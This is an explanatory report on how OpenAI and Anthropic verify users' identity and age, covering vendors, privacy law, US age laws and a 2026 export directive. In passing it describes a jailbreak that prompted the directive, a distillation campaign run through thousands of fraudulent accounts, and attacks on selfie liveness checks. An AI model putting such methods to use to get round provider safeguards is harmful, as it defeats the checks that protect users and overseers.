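# Identity verification for AI services: vendor checks, privacy law, and alternatives such as national ID cards checked in person

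## What an identity check is, and which AI services run one

Identity verification means establishing that an account holder is a particular real person, usually from an official document such as a passport. Banks have done this for decades under "know your customer" rules, which require them to find out who their customers are. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began asking some developers for a government ID in April 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began asking some of its users about a year later. The process is similar at both companies. The user photographs an identity document and takes a live selfie if asked, and an outside company checks the result.

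Neither company checks every user. Whether a user has to verify their identity depends on the product they want, sometimes on their country, and sometimes on what software infers from their account activity. Both companies often rewrite their help pages, so any statement of the rules needs a date.

### Four checks that go by one name

Companies and reporters use "verification" to mean several different things, so a person deciding whether to hand over a passport should know which one the service is asking for.

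Identity verification in the strict sense ties an account to a named person. If it succeeds, the provider has grounds to believe that the account belongs to the person whose name, birth date and face appear in a particular passport.

Authentication happens afterwards, when somebody signs in, and checks only whether they are the same person who held the account before. It doesn't require a name. Passwords and emailed codes are both forms of authentication. OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* lists the company's reasons for adding such a step: a sign-in from a new device or an unusual place, a change to sensitive account details, or a security check that the user requested. The user then confirms the request in the mobile app or types in a code, neither of which gives OpenAI any information about who they are.

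A provider may want both an ID check and a passkey (a cryptographic credential that replaces a password), since neither can do the other's job. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a programme in which an ID check first connects a real person to the account, and a passkey then protects the account at every later login. If a service checks a passport once and then accepts a weak password, it has evidence of who opened the account but little evidence of who is using it today.

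Age assurance is any method of establishing whether someone is above or below a certain age, with or without identifying them. Software can guess age from behaviour or estimate it from a photograph of the person's face, and a document can prove a date of birth. Only the document names the person, and the company that inspects it can tell the service just whether the person is old enough. A service that only has to keep children out therefore doesn't need anyone's name.

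Business verification confirms that an organisation exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. The applicant gives a legal name, an address and a registration or tax number, which a reviewer can compare with public records. The check is meant to cover the firm, but the employee who fills in the form often has to show a personal ID as well, so it is worth finding out whose ID will be needed before setting up a company account.

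### Who takes part, and who answers for the data

An identity check involves three parties besides the user. The provider is the company that offers the AI service and decides to ask for the check. The vendor is the outside company that carries it out. Persona Identities, an American firm, does this for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Yoti, a British firm, has handled age checks for Anthropic. The document issuer is the state that printed the passport or card. When a check relies on photographs, the issuer normally takes no part, and the vendor judges from a picture of the document whether it is genuine.

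The vendor usually also judges whether the selfie shows the same face as the document. Its software may do this by computing a face template, a numerical description of a face that can be compared with another. It may also run a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a picture or recording, is in front of the camera, commonly by having the person turn their head from side to side.

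Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Holding the data does not by itself make a company the controller. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* (August 2026 version) describes the company as the controller of verification data, meaning that it sets the rules for how the data are used and how long anyone keeps them. Persona stores the ID images and selfies, but Anthropic can open the records through Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

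A company can be the controller of some of a person's data and the processor of other data. Until July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy gave the example of an employer that provides staff with Claude accounts, in which the employer was the controller of the staff's conversations and Anthropic was the processor. If one of those employees also has to show a passport, Anthropic may be the processor of their chats and the controller of their ID.

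### OpenAI: developers, security researchers and suspected teenagers

Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that before OpenAI asked developers for a passport, it already had Persona check new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists from around the world, and could add further checks or a manual review where it saw a reason. Comparing a name with a list does not verify identity, because it doesn't prove that the name is the user's own.

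OpenAI introduced its ID check for developers, called Verified Organization, in April 2025. Passing it gave an organisation access to the more advanced models in the API, the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. The applicant needed a valid government ID from a supported country, and one ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said the check was a response to a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its usage policies. Shortly before, it had announced that it had removed accounts from China and North Korea that it believed were engaged in surveillance and influence operations.

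By October 2026 the scheme had expanded beyond the API. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for business verification, identity verification or both before it opens certain products, features, models or programmes. Advertisers, for instance, need only the business check. That check covers the firm's legal name as it appears in official records, its address, an identifier such as a tax number and, if OpenAI asks for it, proof that the applicant may act for the firm. OpenAI may compare these details with business registers or tax records and run a risk screening.

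OpenAI has removed the 90-day window from its identity check rules, and an individual can now verify only one account or organisation. Further attempts may lead OpenAI to block access. This restricts freelance developers who set up API accounts for several clients, since they can verify only one. A company should choose carefully whose passport it uses.

OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, state or provincial ID cards, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, if the document is an unexpired physical original and shows a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. Staff cannot manually overturn a result, and OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions. Users who fail the check keep whatever access they had.

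Ordinary ChatGPT users can also face an ID check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally needs more information to make sure users are eligible, that this may include a copy of a government ID, and that it makes no exceptions. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article whose title says ChatGPT now requires face scans too, dated the arrival of a consumer pop-up to 17 June 2026 and inferred a wide rollout from it. Its main evidence was one developer's screenshot of a prompt asking for a document and a live video with head turns and blinking. The screenshot shows that the prompt existed, but not how many people saw it.

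OpenAI's most demanding scheme is Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's public models refuse many requests that involve attacking computer systems, which hinders people whose job is to find weaknesses before criminals do. Daybreak relaxes some of those refusals for approved users, at two levels named Blue and Red. Biometric Update reported that Persona checks individuals using a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals such as the state of the applicant's device.

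Under the rules that OpenAI had published by November 2026, an individual needs, besides an ID, a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security, and at least one physical security key that meets FIDO2, a standard for signing in without a password. A user must have all of these in place before starting the identity check. The key must store its credential so that nobody can copy it off the device, and it must be able to prove its model to OpenAI when the user registers it. A passkey on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not qualify. Biometric Update had reported a deadline of 1 September 2026 for existing members, but OpenAI's later page gives 1 October.

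In Daybreak, identity verification is separate from authentication. OpenAI can suspend a member's access if their sign-in setup no longer complies, even though they remain identity-verified. A member who loses approval this way has to fix the setup and go through identity verification again, with no guarantee of approval, but keeps their ChatGPT account and chats throughout. Under the stricter sign-in rules, a user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. Support staff cannot restore access, even if the user could produce the passport that OpenAI's vendor once examined. Organisations follow a separate route, in which OpenAI may vet the company and skip the individual ID check.

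The age check affects a different group of users and began on 20 January 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. ChatGPT allows teenagers but gives them extra protections, and software decides which accounts should have them. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the general topics a person talks about, when they use the service, and how long the account has existed. The prediction can overrule the birth date the user gave at sign-up, and it can change later, so an adult's account may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens after months of ordinary use. That version reduces graphic violence and sexual or violent role-play, among other things, and limits some features.

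An adult placed there by mistake can correct it through Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Users may cover the document number before uploading the picture, since only the name, birth date and photograph have to be visible. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but never the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. Once an account has passed, OpenAI stops running age prediction on it. Where the option is available, people who don't want software to guess their age from their conversations can therefore show Persona their face or a document instead.

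In most places an adult can ignore the request and carry on with teen protections. But according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the law in some locations requires the check, and users who miss the deadline may have their access restricted. OpenAI has deactivated accounts in Italy for this reason. Owners can recover these accounts through a check run by Stripe, the payments company, but that check doesn't change their age status. An adult in Italy who missed the deadline and wants the teen protections removed may therefore have to prove their age twice, to two vendors.

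### Anthropic: from a limited check to a published policy

Anthropic added a limited ID check to Claude in April 2026, with Persona as the vendor. Its privacy policy at the time, in force since January, had no clause devoted to data from ID checks. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new wording, Anthropic added a clause on "Verification Data" in the version it published on 8 June 2026, which took effect on 8 July.

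Under that clause, Anthropic may ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". If they agree, the data it collects can include an image of the ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, facial geometry templates, and the result of the check. Anthropic adds that some jurisdictions may regard the templates as biometric data. Collecting these images seems to conflict with the help page, where the company says it does not copy or store them. Both statements can be true if Anthropic, as controller, collects the images through Persona and leaves them there.

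Users noticed that the clause does not define the circumstances. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* described an angry Reddit discussion, partly about Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, had already answered the same complaint when the chat service Discord used Persona for age checks, saying that Thiel has no board seat and no part in running the company. The announcement also came in the same weeks as a US export control directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models, so people could easily connect the identity check to the directive, though the help page ties the check to abuse prevention, usage policies and legal obligations in general.

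SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a June 2026 statement by Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman that the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. By that account, the ID check helps people who would otherwise lose access.

The August 2026 help page has a wider scope. According to Anthropic, users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, as part of routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. None of these triggers requires the account to have been flagged. Anthropic may have extended the scheme since June, so the difference doesn't show that it misdescribed its plans then. A user who sees the prompt today cannot tell from it whether they are under suspicion.

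Reports from October 2026 suggest that some people now have to pass the check when they log in. *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации* (Балакирев, 2026), an article on the Russian state broadcaster's site that draws on the newspaper Izvestia, describes a login notice that sends users to Anthropic's Verification Portal. Before they can use Claude, they have to choose the country that issued their passport, upload a photo of it and take a selfie while turning their head.

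Some users who complied with an identity check still lost their accounts. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) gathered complaints from people who had shown Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) added detail on one of them, a paying subscriber who lives in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers the service. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but its published rules do not make Russian citizenship a ground for suspension, and nobody has confirmed that the documents caused the bans.

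To verify itself with Anthropic, an organisation supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. The applicant also needs a physical photo ID and a phone with a camera, so the business check includes a personal one. The July 2026 privacy changes are a poor guide for these applicants because Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) and excludes Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform. An administrator on one of the excluded services should read the firm's contract alongside the help page.

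Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak is the Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted security professionals work with fewer interruptions from Claude's safeguards. In the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* the company divides it into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and the confirmation of suspected weaknesses. Individuals can apply for this tier only, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
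- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems; testing a client's systems needs a separate approval. It is for organisations, which must show evidence such as testers' professional certificates, a register entry or a redacted test report.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

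The lowest tier requires only an ID, a description of the work and some assurances about account security. Higher tiers depend more on proof of what the organisation does than on a passport. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons the company might reject an organisation that no ID card could resolve, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that a government could compel access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or police bodies.

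From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant multi-factor sign-in and no longer permits long-lived API keys, the strings of characters that software uses to identify itself to the service. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down keep access to the generally available models and can reapply after seven days.

Claude is for adults only, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no teenage version to move a doubtful account into. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of a user under 18 and emails the owner a link to Yoti. The owner can let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, upload a photo of an ID, or share an "over 18" attribute from Yoti's app if they already have it. Anthropic receives a pass or a fail and restores the account after a pass. The July privacy policy also covers age checks and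 lists much more data than a pass or a fail, so the May description may no longer hold in every case.

On phones, Anthropic sometimes needs no vendor. New laws in some US states require app stores to establish their users' ages and tell app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company's mobile app turns away anyone whom the App Store or Play Store reports as under 18. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age, so an adult reported as a minor has to contact Apple or Google, or the parent who set up the family account.

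### The rules side by side

| Scheme and date of the rules | Whom it concerns | What the user must provide | Vendor | Cost of refusing or failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business and identity verification, October 2026 | Those who want certain products, models or programmes | Physical ID, selfie on request; business records for firms | Not named | No new access; existing access stays |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals, November 2026 | Security researchers who want fewer refusals | ID check, paid plan, hardware key | Persona | Standard model access |
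| OpenAI, age prediction, November 2026 | Accounts that software takes for a minor's | Selfie, ID or both | Persona | Teen protections stay on |
| OpenAI, compulsory age check in Italy, 2026 | Users in Italy | Selfie, ID or both | Persona; Stripe for account recovery | Restricted access or deactivation |
| Anthropic, identity and business verification, August 2026 | Users of certain capabilities; integrity, safety and compliance checks | Physical ID, selfie on request; business details for firms | Persona | No general rule published; reports of a block at login |
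| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program, December 2026 | Security professionals | ID or business check, account of the work, security assurances | Persona | Generally available models only |
| Anthropic, age check, May 2026 | Accounts with signs of a user under 18 | Selfie estimate, ID photo or Yoti app | Yoti | Account stays disabled |

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse digital documents for identity verification. OpenAI's October 2026 rules exclude mobile driving licences, digital ID cards and electronic replicas, along with scans and screenshots. Anthropic's August rules also exclude digital and mobile IDs, and its cyber programme still asked for the physical document in December. Neither company gives a reason. A plausible one is that vendors work from a photograph of the document. They can look for signs of tampering in a photograph of a plastic card, but a photograph of a phone screen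 proves very little.

The result is awkward for people whose official ID is on their phone, and it doesn't help people without a camera phone. National ID card holders are better placed because both companies accept the card, but only as something to photograph. Many of these cards have a chip that can prove electronically that its data are genuine, but the published rules make no use of it. Yoti's app is the exception, and it is used only to show that someone is over 18.

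The consequences of refusing an identity check vary far more than the information the companies ask for. A developer who declines OpenAI's organisation check loses nothing they already had. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager loses some features and some kinds of content by refusing, while an adult whom Anthropic takes for a teenager loses access to Claude. Anthropic's privacy policy introduces its list of verification data with the words "If you choose to do so", which fairly describes the position of a security researcher who wants an extra tier of access, but a paying subscriber who is blocked at login must provide a passport or lose the account.

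## Deciding whether a check is needed and what it must prove

A passport gives a provider a name, date of birth, nationality, document number and portrait, and a selfie adds a recent picture of the holder's face. Providers rarely need all of this. Before choosing a vendor, a provider should write down the question it wants to answer and what it will do with each possible answer. A user asked to verify their identity can likewise ask which fact about them the service lacks.

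### What each aim requires

An age check requires the least information. A service that excludes children needs only a yes or a no, and one with a teenage version needs an age band. A parent, a phone's operating system or a vendor can supply either without passing on a name, so an identity document is useful mainly for adults whom software has mistaken for children.

To hold each person to one account, the provider has to recognise someone who has registered before, but it doesn't have to know who they are. It needs only a code that is always the same for a given person at that service and means nothing elsewhere. A vendor can produce one by putting the document number through a keyed hash, which uses a secret key to turn the number into a fixed string, and then deleting the number. Somebody still has to inspect an ID once, and many people own both a passport and a driving licence, which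 would produce two codes. The vendor can catch this by comparing each new face with all the earlier ones, but then it has to keep a searchable store of face templates, which is a serious drawback when the aim is only to stop second accounts. If the provider only wants to ration a free trial, a phone number or a payment card is probably good enough.

To apply a rule about location, a provider needs to know only the user's country, and it usually already has decent clues in the network address, billing address and phone number. An ID is poor evidence of location because it shows which state issued it, not where the holder is, as with the Claude subscriber in New Zealand who showed a Russian document.

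A rule about nationality is harder to satisfy. Nationality is a legal status that a state confers, so the provider will almost always need a document from that state that records it.

An applicant can show professional standing with a certificate, an entry in a register, a contract or an employer's word, but not with a passport. The provider also needs to know that a certificate belongs to the applicant, and an ID check can help by confirming the applicant's name. An employer that already has a contract with the provider can instead vouch for its own staff, as Daybreak's route for organisations can allow.

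Tracing someone after abuse is the best reason for a full ID, because somebody must be able to put a name to the account later. A vendor or another trusted body can keep the name and release it only under set conditions, such as a court order, while the provider keeps a reference number. But tracing works only while somebody keeps the record, so a provider that promises to delete everything within days can't also justify the check as a way to trace people later. Providers can also trace some abusers from data they already hold. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced a set of accounts to individual researchers at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek by examining request metadata, the technical details sent with each message to the model.

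A provider can confirm that a business exists by looking up its registered details in public records. It may also need to check who owns the business. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and an employee's passport would not show that a firm is one. Personal ID matters only for deciding whether the applicant may act for the firm. A reply from the company's own internet domain or a signed letter from a director is often enough to establish that. An ID that matches a director's name in the register is stronger evidence, and a provider can reasonably ask for one where a false application could do serious harm.

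### The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals

Of these aims, proving nationality comes closest to requiring a government document from every user, and it was a practical problem for Anthropic for eighteen days in June 2026.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive about two of its models. Fable 5 was open to the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a more limited group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's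 safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

If Anthropic had tried to keep the models running for Americans, a location check would have wrongly admitted a French engineer working in Boston, whom the order covered, and wrongly shut out an American on holiday in Paris, whom it did not cover.

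A driving licence would have been little better. American states issue licences to foreign residents as well as citizens, and most of the cards do not record nationality. Even a card that meets the federal Real ID standard shows only that the holder proved citizenship or some form of lawful status. A few northern states issue an "enhanced" licence only to citizens, but a provider couldn't build a national scheme on those. So an identity check that accepts driving licences, as OpenAI's does, can correctly identify someone without establishing their nationality.

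A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans have none. A foreign passport does not rule out US citizenship, since the holder may be a citizen of both countries. It is also unclear exactly whom the order covered. US export regulations normally treat permanent residents (green card holders) like citizens. Anthropic's statement does not define "foreign national", so a green card holder could not have told from it whether the order applied to them.

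Anthropic's statement gives one reason for disabling the models for everybody, "to ensure compliance", and does not mention citizenship checks, either as something the company tried or as something it lacked. Many people still took the shutdown as proof that Anthropic could not check citizenship, but that explanation came from commentators. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* said that the company had "no way of applying that rule at the moment". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) kept closer to the facts, noting only that the company disabled the models for all customers rather than attempting to separate them by nationality.

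The commentators' inference is plausible. Anthropic's ID check was still new and limited, so the company probably had no nationality on file for most users. But the same decision would make sense even if Anthropic could have sorted some users by nationality, because the order arrived on a Friday evening without explanation, Anthropic treated it as effective immediately, and every mistake would have breached an export control.

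A check on account holders would also have missed a large share of the people using the models. Greenberg Traurig points out that businesses call Claude through the API from their own tools, sales platforms and automated agents. Anthropic sees one corporate customer where there may be thousands of users. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export", so an American firm with a single foreign contractor could have had a compliance problem of its own. The law firm advised companies to work out which staff could reach the two models, directly or through another product, and to record when that access stopped.

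The way the order ended gives little support for nationality checks. On 26 June the government eased it by institution, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. The Commerce Department terminated the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic and reports that access would return from 1 July.

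Collecting everyone's citizenship now, in case another such order comes, would create a vast store of passport data for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The rule it would guard against has applied once and lasted less than three weeks, and the data would still not cover the staff of corporate customers. A more proportionate preparation is to follow Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses to know which products depend on which model and have a substitute ready.

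### Which laws require a check

Some providers are legally required to run a check. OpenAI already treats Italian law as requiring an age check. In the United States, the laws and bills specific to chatbots are mostly about age, and the strictest are not yet in force.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Extra protection for users whom a companion chatbot's operator knows to be minors | In force |
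| California Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043 (2025) | Devices and app stores pass on an age bracket; apps must request it | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots use that bracket or treat every user as a child | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
| California AB 1709 (2026) | Social media companies drop "addictive" features for under-16s or exclude them | Signed 10 September 2026 |
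| Federal GUARD Act | Age verification for AI companions; no minors | Passed a Senate committee on 30 April 2026; not law in mid-November |
| Federal House package | Online safety rules for children | Passed the House in June 2026; not law in mid-November |

California's older chatbot law is already in effect, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, but it gives operators little reason to find out users' ages. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law's rules for minors apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is under 18, and the statute doesn't explain how an operator comes to know. A company that never asks users their age can therefore reasonably argue that it didn't know a user was a minor.

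The Digital Age Assurance Act weakens that argument. From January, according to the privacy organisation EPIC, device makers and app stores have to collect users' ages. According to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*, parents enter a child's age when they first set up a phone, tablet or laptop, and the device then tells apps which of four age brackets the user belongs to. Nobody has to show photo ID. An app's developer must request this signal when the user downloads and launches the app. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the Act, a developer that receives the signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal, and that knowledge extends to every other way of reaching the same service. The system is only as accurate as what somebody typed in during set-up, but California's legislators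 accepted that weakness and avoided collecting millions of documents.

Adam's Law builds on the signal. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and was one of 13 child safety bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on one day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Padilla's office for the bill's authors, calls the age bracket "privacy protective".

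The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives the operator of a companion chatbot two options. It can determine age through the device signal, or under a separate rule in the state's Health and Safety Code if the signal yields nothing. Or it can give every user the protections meant for children without determining age. Those protections include turning off memory of past conversations and limiting use to an hour per session and two hours a day. The operator may not relax these settings for anyone until it actually knows that the person is an adult. Heavy users would soon want to prove their age, so a provider that chose the second option to avoid age checks might end up running many of them.

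Some details matter for anyone planning a system:

- The age rule covers services that exclude children. Such an operator must also publish a description of how it complies.
- The law exempts chatbots that an employer offers only to its staff, and those that a college or university offers only for educational use.
- Only a parent may change a child's default settings, yet the law sets no method for confirming that an adult is the child's parent or guardian. A passport check on the adult would not confirm it either.
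- Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

Unlike the main safety duties, the section on determining age has no start date of its own. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date. A careful operator would therefore plan for the age rule to apply in January, six months before most of the protections that depend on it.

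Congress may go further. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from the senator's office, reports a unanimous committee vote for a bill that would ban AI companions for minors. Such a ban means checking the age of every user, including adults. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that the bill calls for "reasonable age verification" and repeated checks, so people would have to provide ID, biometric identifiers or financial data every time they talked to a companion. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 per violation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that companies facing penalties that large would shut young people out of even basic tools rather than make fine distinctions.

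The House passed its kids' online safety package by 267 votes to 117 without a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against harm. Senators consider that provision essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of which deal with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House bills "toothless". As of 17 November, senators still hoped to attach online safety provisions to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). A provider can't rely on any of these texts yet, and they differ so much that building a federal compliance system now would be guesswork.

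Rules that would make AI companies identify their customers, as banks must, are less advanced than the age laws. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal was not binding, and it concerned people who rent computing power, so even a final rule in those terms would not have required a chatbot company to ask an ordinary subscriber for a passport.

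### Whether checks reduce misuse

If no law requires an identity check, the provider has to justify it by its results, and there is little public evidence on results. Anthropic's figures on fraudulent accounts are the most useful starting point, although they describe the problem before the company had an ID check.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's terms forbid this. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Much of the access came through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic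 banned one account, another replaced it.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, in an article that also argues for keeping US chip export controls. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Still, the figures are specific enough to test whether an ID check would have stopped the alleged activity.

An identity check would probably have hurt the big reseller. If every account had required its own passport and face, a network of 20,000 accounts would have needed 20,000 people or 20,000 convincing forgeries, and each ban would have used one up. Moonshot's campaign, by contrast, used hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic, which works out at more than 3,000 exchanges per account. A well-funded company could find a few hundred people willing to show their own genuine documents, and even a perfect check would pass them all because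 they are who they claim to be.

Anthropic caught the campaigns by looking at behaviour, noticing identical timing across accounts, shared payment methods and the same narrow kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. It attributed the campaigns to particular labs through network addresses, request metadata and tips from industry partners. A check at sign-up could not have detected these patterns because they did not exist yet.

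The article describes one change to verification. Anthropic tightened it for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the routes that fraudsters exploited most often. All three depend on a claim about status. To find out whether a company is really a startup, a provider needs to examine the company, and checking the supposed founder's passport adds only a little.

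The most useful figure for judging an ID check would be the price of a replacement account. Resellers need a steady supply of accounts, and a check deters them to the extent that it makes each new one more expensive. If an account that has passed an ID check costs far more than one that hasn't, the check is working against resellers. If the difference is a few dollars, it stops only casual abusers. Anthropic published no prices. OpenAI justified its developer check by pointing to a small minority of rule-breakers, but that doesn't measure the check's effect. Either company could settle much of the argument by publishing how often it bans verified accounts and comparable unverified accounts for abuse.

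Until then, the case for checks rests largely on reasoning. Checks could plausibly deter people with something to lose. Someone tempted to use a chatbot for fraud or harassment may think again if the account can be traced to their real name, and someone the provider has banned can't simply return with a new email address. Checks are less likely to deter a state-backed group, which can recruit people to lend their identities and whose members may be out of reach of any court that would hear the complaint.

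Wider access for defenders is a better argument for a check, because the user gets something in return. The June directive shows how the same request can serve an attacker or a defender. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that worried the government essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which the company said defenders do every day. Anthropic also acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. A provider that can confirm what someone does for a living can relax the safeguards for that person alone. An ID alone wouldn't justify this, since it shows only who the person is.

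Open-weight models limit what any account check can achieve. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, so users don't need an account that a provider could verify or ban. DeepSeek and Moonshot both release models this way. TechInformed noted in February that all three accused labs had models in the top 15 on the performance leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Someone turned away by Claude or ChatGPT can use one of these instead. Checks therefore make most sense where the provider's model can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot, and a provider should expect those abilities to change every few months as open models improve.

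The harm to ordinary users is harder to measure. Some people who would ask a chatbot about an illness, a violent partner, an immigration problem or a political cause will stop asking once the account is tied to their legal name. A general ID check would affect people with free accounts the most, because paying customers have usually given up part of their anonymity already by using a payment card. Some people have no current passport or licence and would lose access. A vendor may hold the documents separately from the conversations, which gives some protection, but only until the provider chooses to connect the two or a court orders it to. Providers can avoid most of this harm by tying the check to the particular capability that creates the danger, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their cybersecurity programmes, and leaving ordinary conversation open to people who would rather not give a name.

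## How a vendor check works and how often it errs

Whether a check is proportionate also depends on how well it separates honest applicants from impostors. The vendor's software runs a series of separate tests, each of which produces an estimate. Persona, one such vendor, calls these tests "probabilistic" in *What are Verification Checks?*, a lesson for its customers, and says that no single test guarantees that somebody is who they claim to be.

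### From the prompt to the result

The check starts on the provider's site and then moves to the vendor's. *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, axinc-ai's screenshot guide for developers, describes OpenAI's version. The applicant chooses to verify in the organisation's settings and is taken to Persona's platform, where they tick a box consenting to the processing of biometric information. Anyone who started on a computer scans a QR code and continues on a phone. The applicant picks a country and document type, photographs the document and follows the instructions for the face scan. If the check succeeds, OpenAI's settings page shows the organisation as verified.

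The software first checks the photograph of the document. Persona's *Verification Checks* sorts failures into two types. If the image is blurry or part of the card is covered, Persona gives the user a hint for taking a better one. If the information looks false or altered, the software records possible fraud, and Persona mentions no hint for the user, so someone who gets a plain refusal may never learn why.

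The vendor also reads the text, so it now holds the name, birth date and document number as data as well as in a picture. Then it tests whether the document is genuine. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written mainly for federal agencies, give a good idea of what this involves. The software should confirm that the document has the right format, look for security features and signs of tampering, and compare the printed details with those in the barcode or the machine-readable lines at the foot of a passport page. Persona can also compare the document with details the user gave earlier. Some vendors also use manual reviewers, as Stripe's *Verification checks* mentions, so an employee or contractor may look at the passport too.

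A phone camera is poorly suited to checking whether an ID is genuine. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged IDs (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), an examiner holding the card can feel raised print and look at it under ultraviolet light, while a phone picture adds blur, distortion and compression. Reading the chip in a passport or ID card avoids these problems because the issuer has protected the data cryptographically. Ping Identity, another vendor, offers chip reading, but only on mobile devices.

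The user then takes a selfie. By default, according to Persona's *Selfie Verification*, this means three pictures, one facing the camera and one turned to each side, although a provider can require only the front view. The liveness check has to detect both presentation attacks, in which somebody holds something false up to the camera, and injection attacks, in which they feed false images into the system without using the camera. Vendors therefore examine the device as well as the face. Entrust's *Facial Similarity reports*, for instance, explains that the company tells its customers when it finds evidence of a fake webcam or of software imitating a phone.

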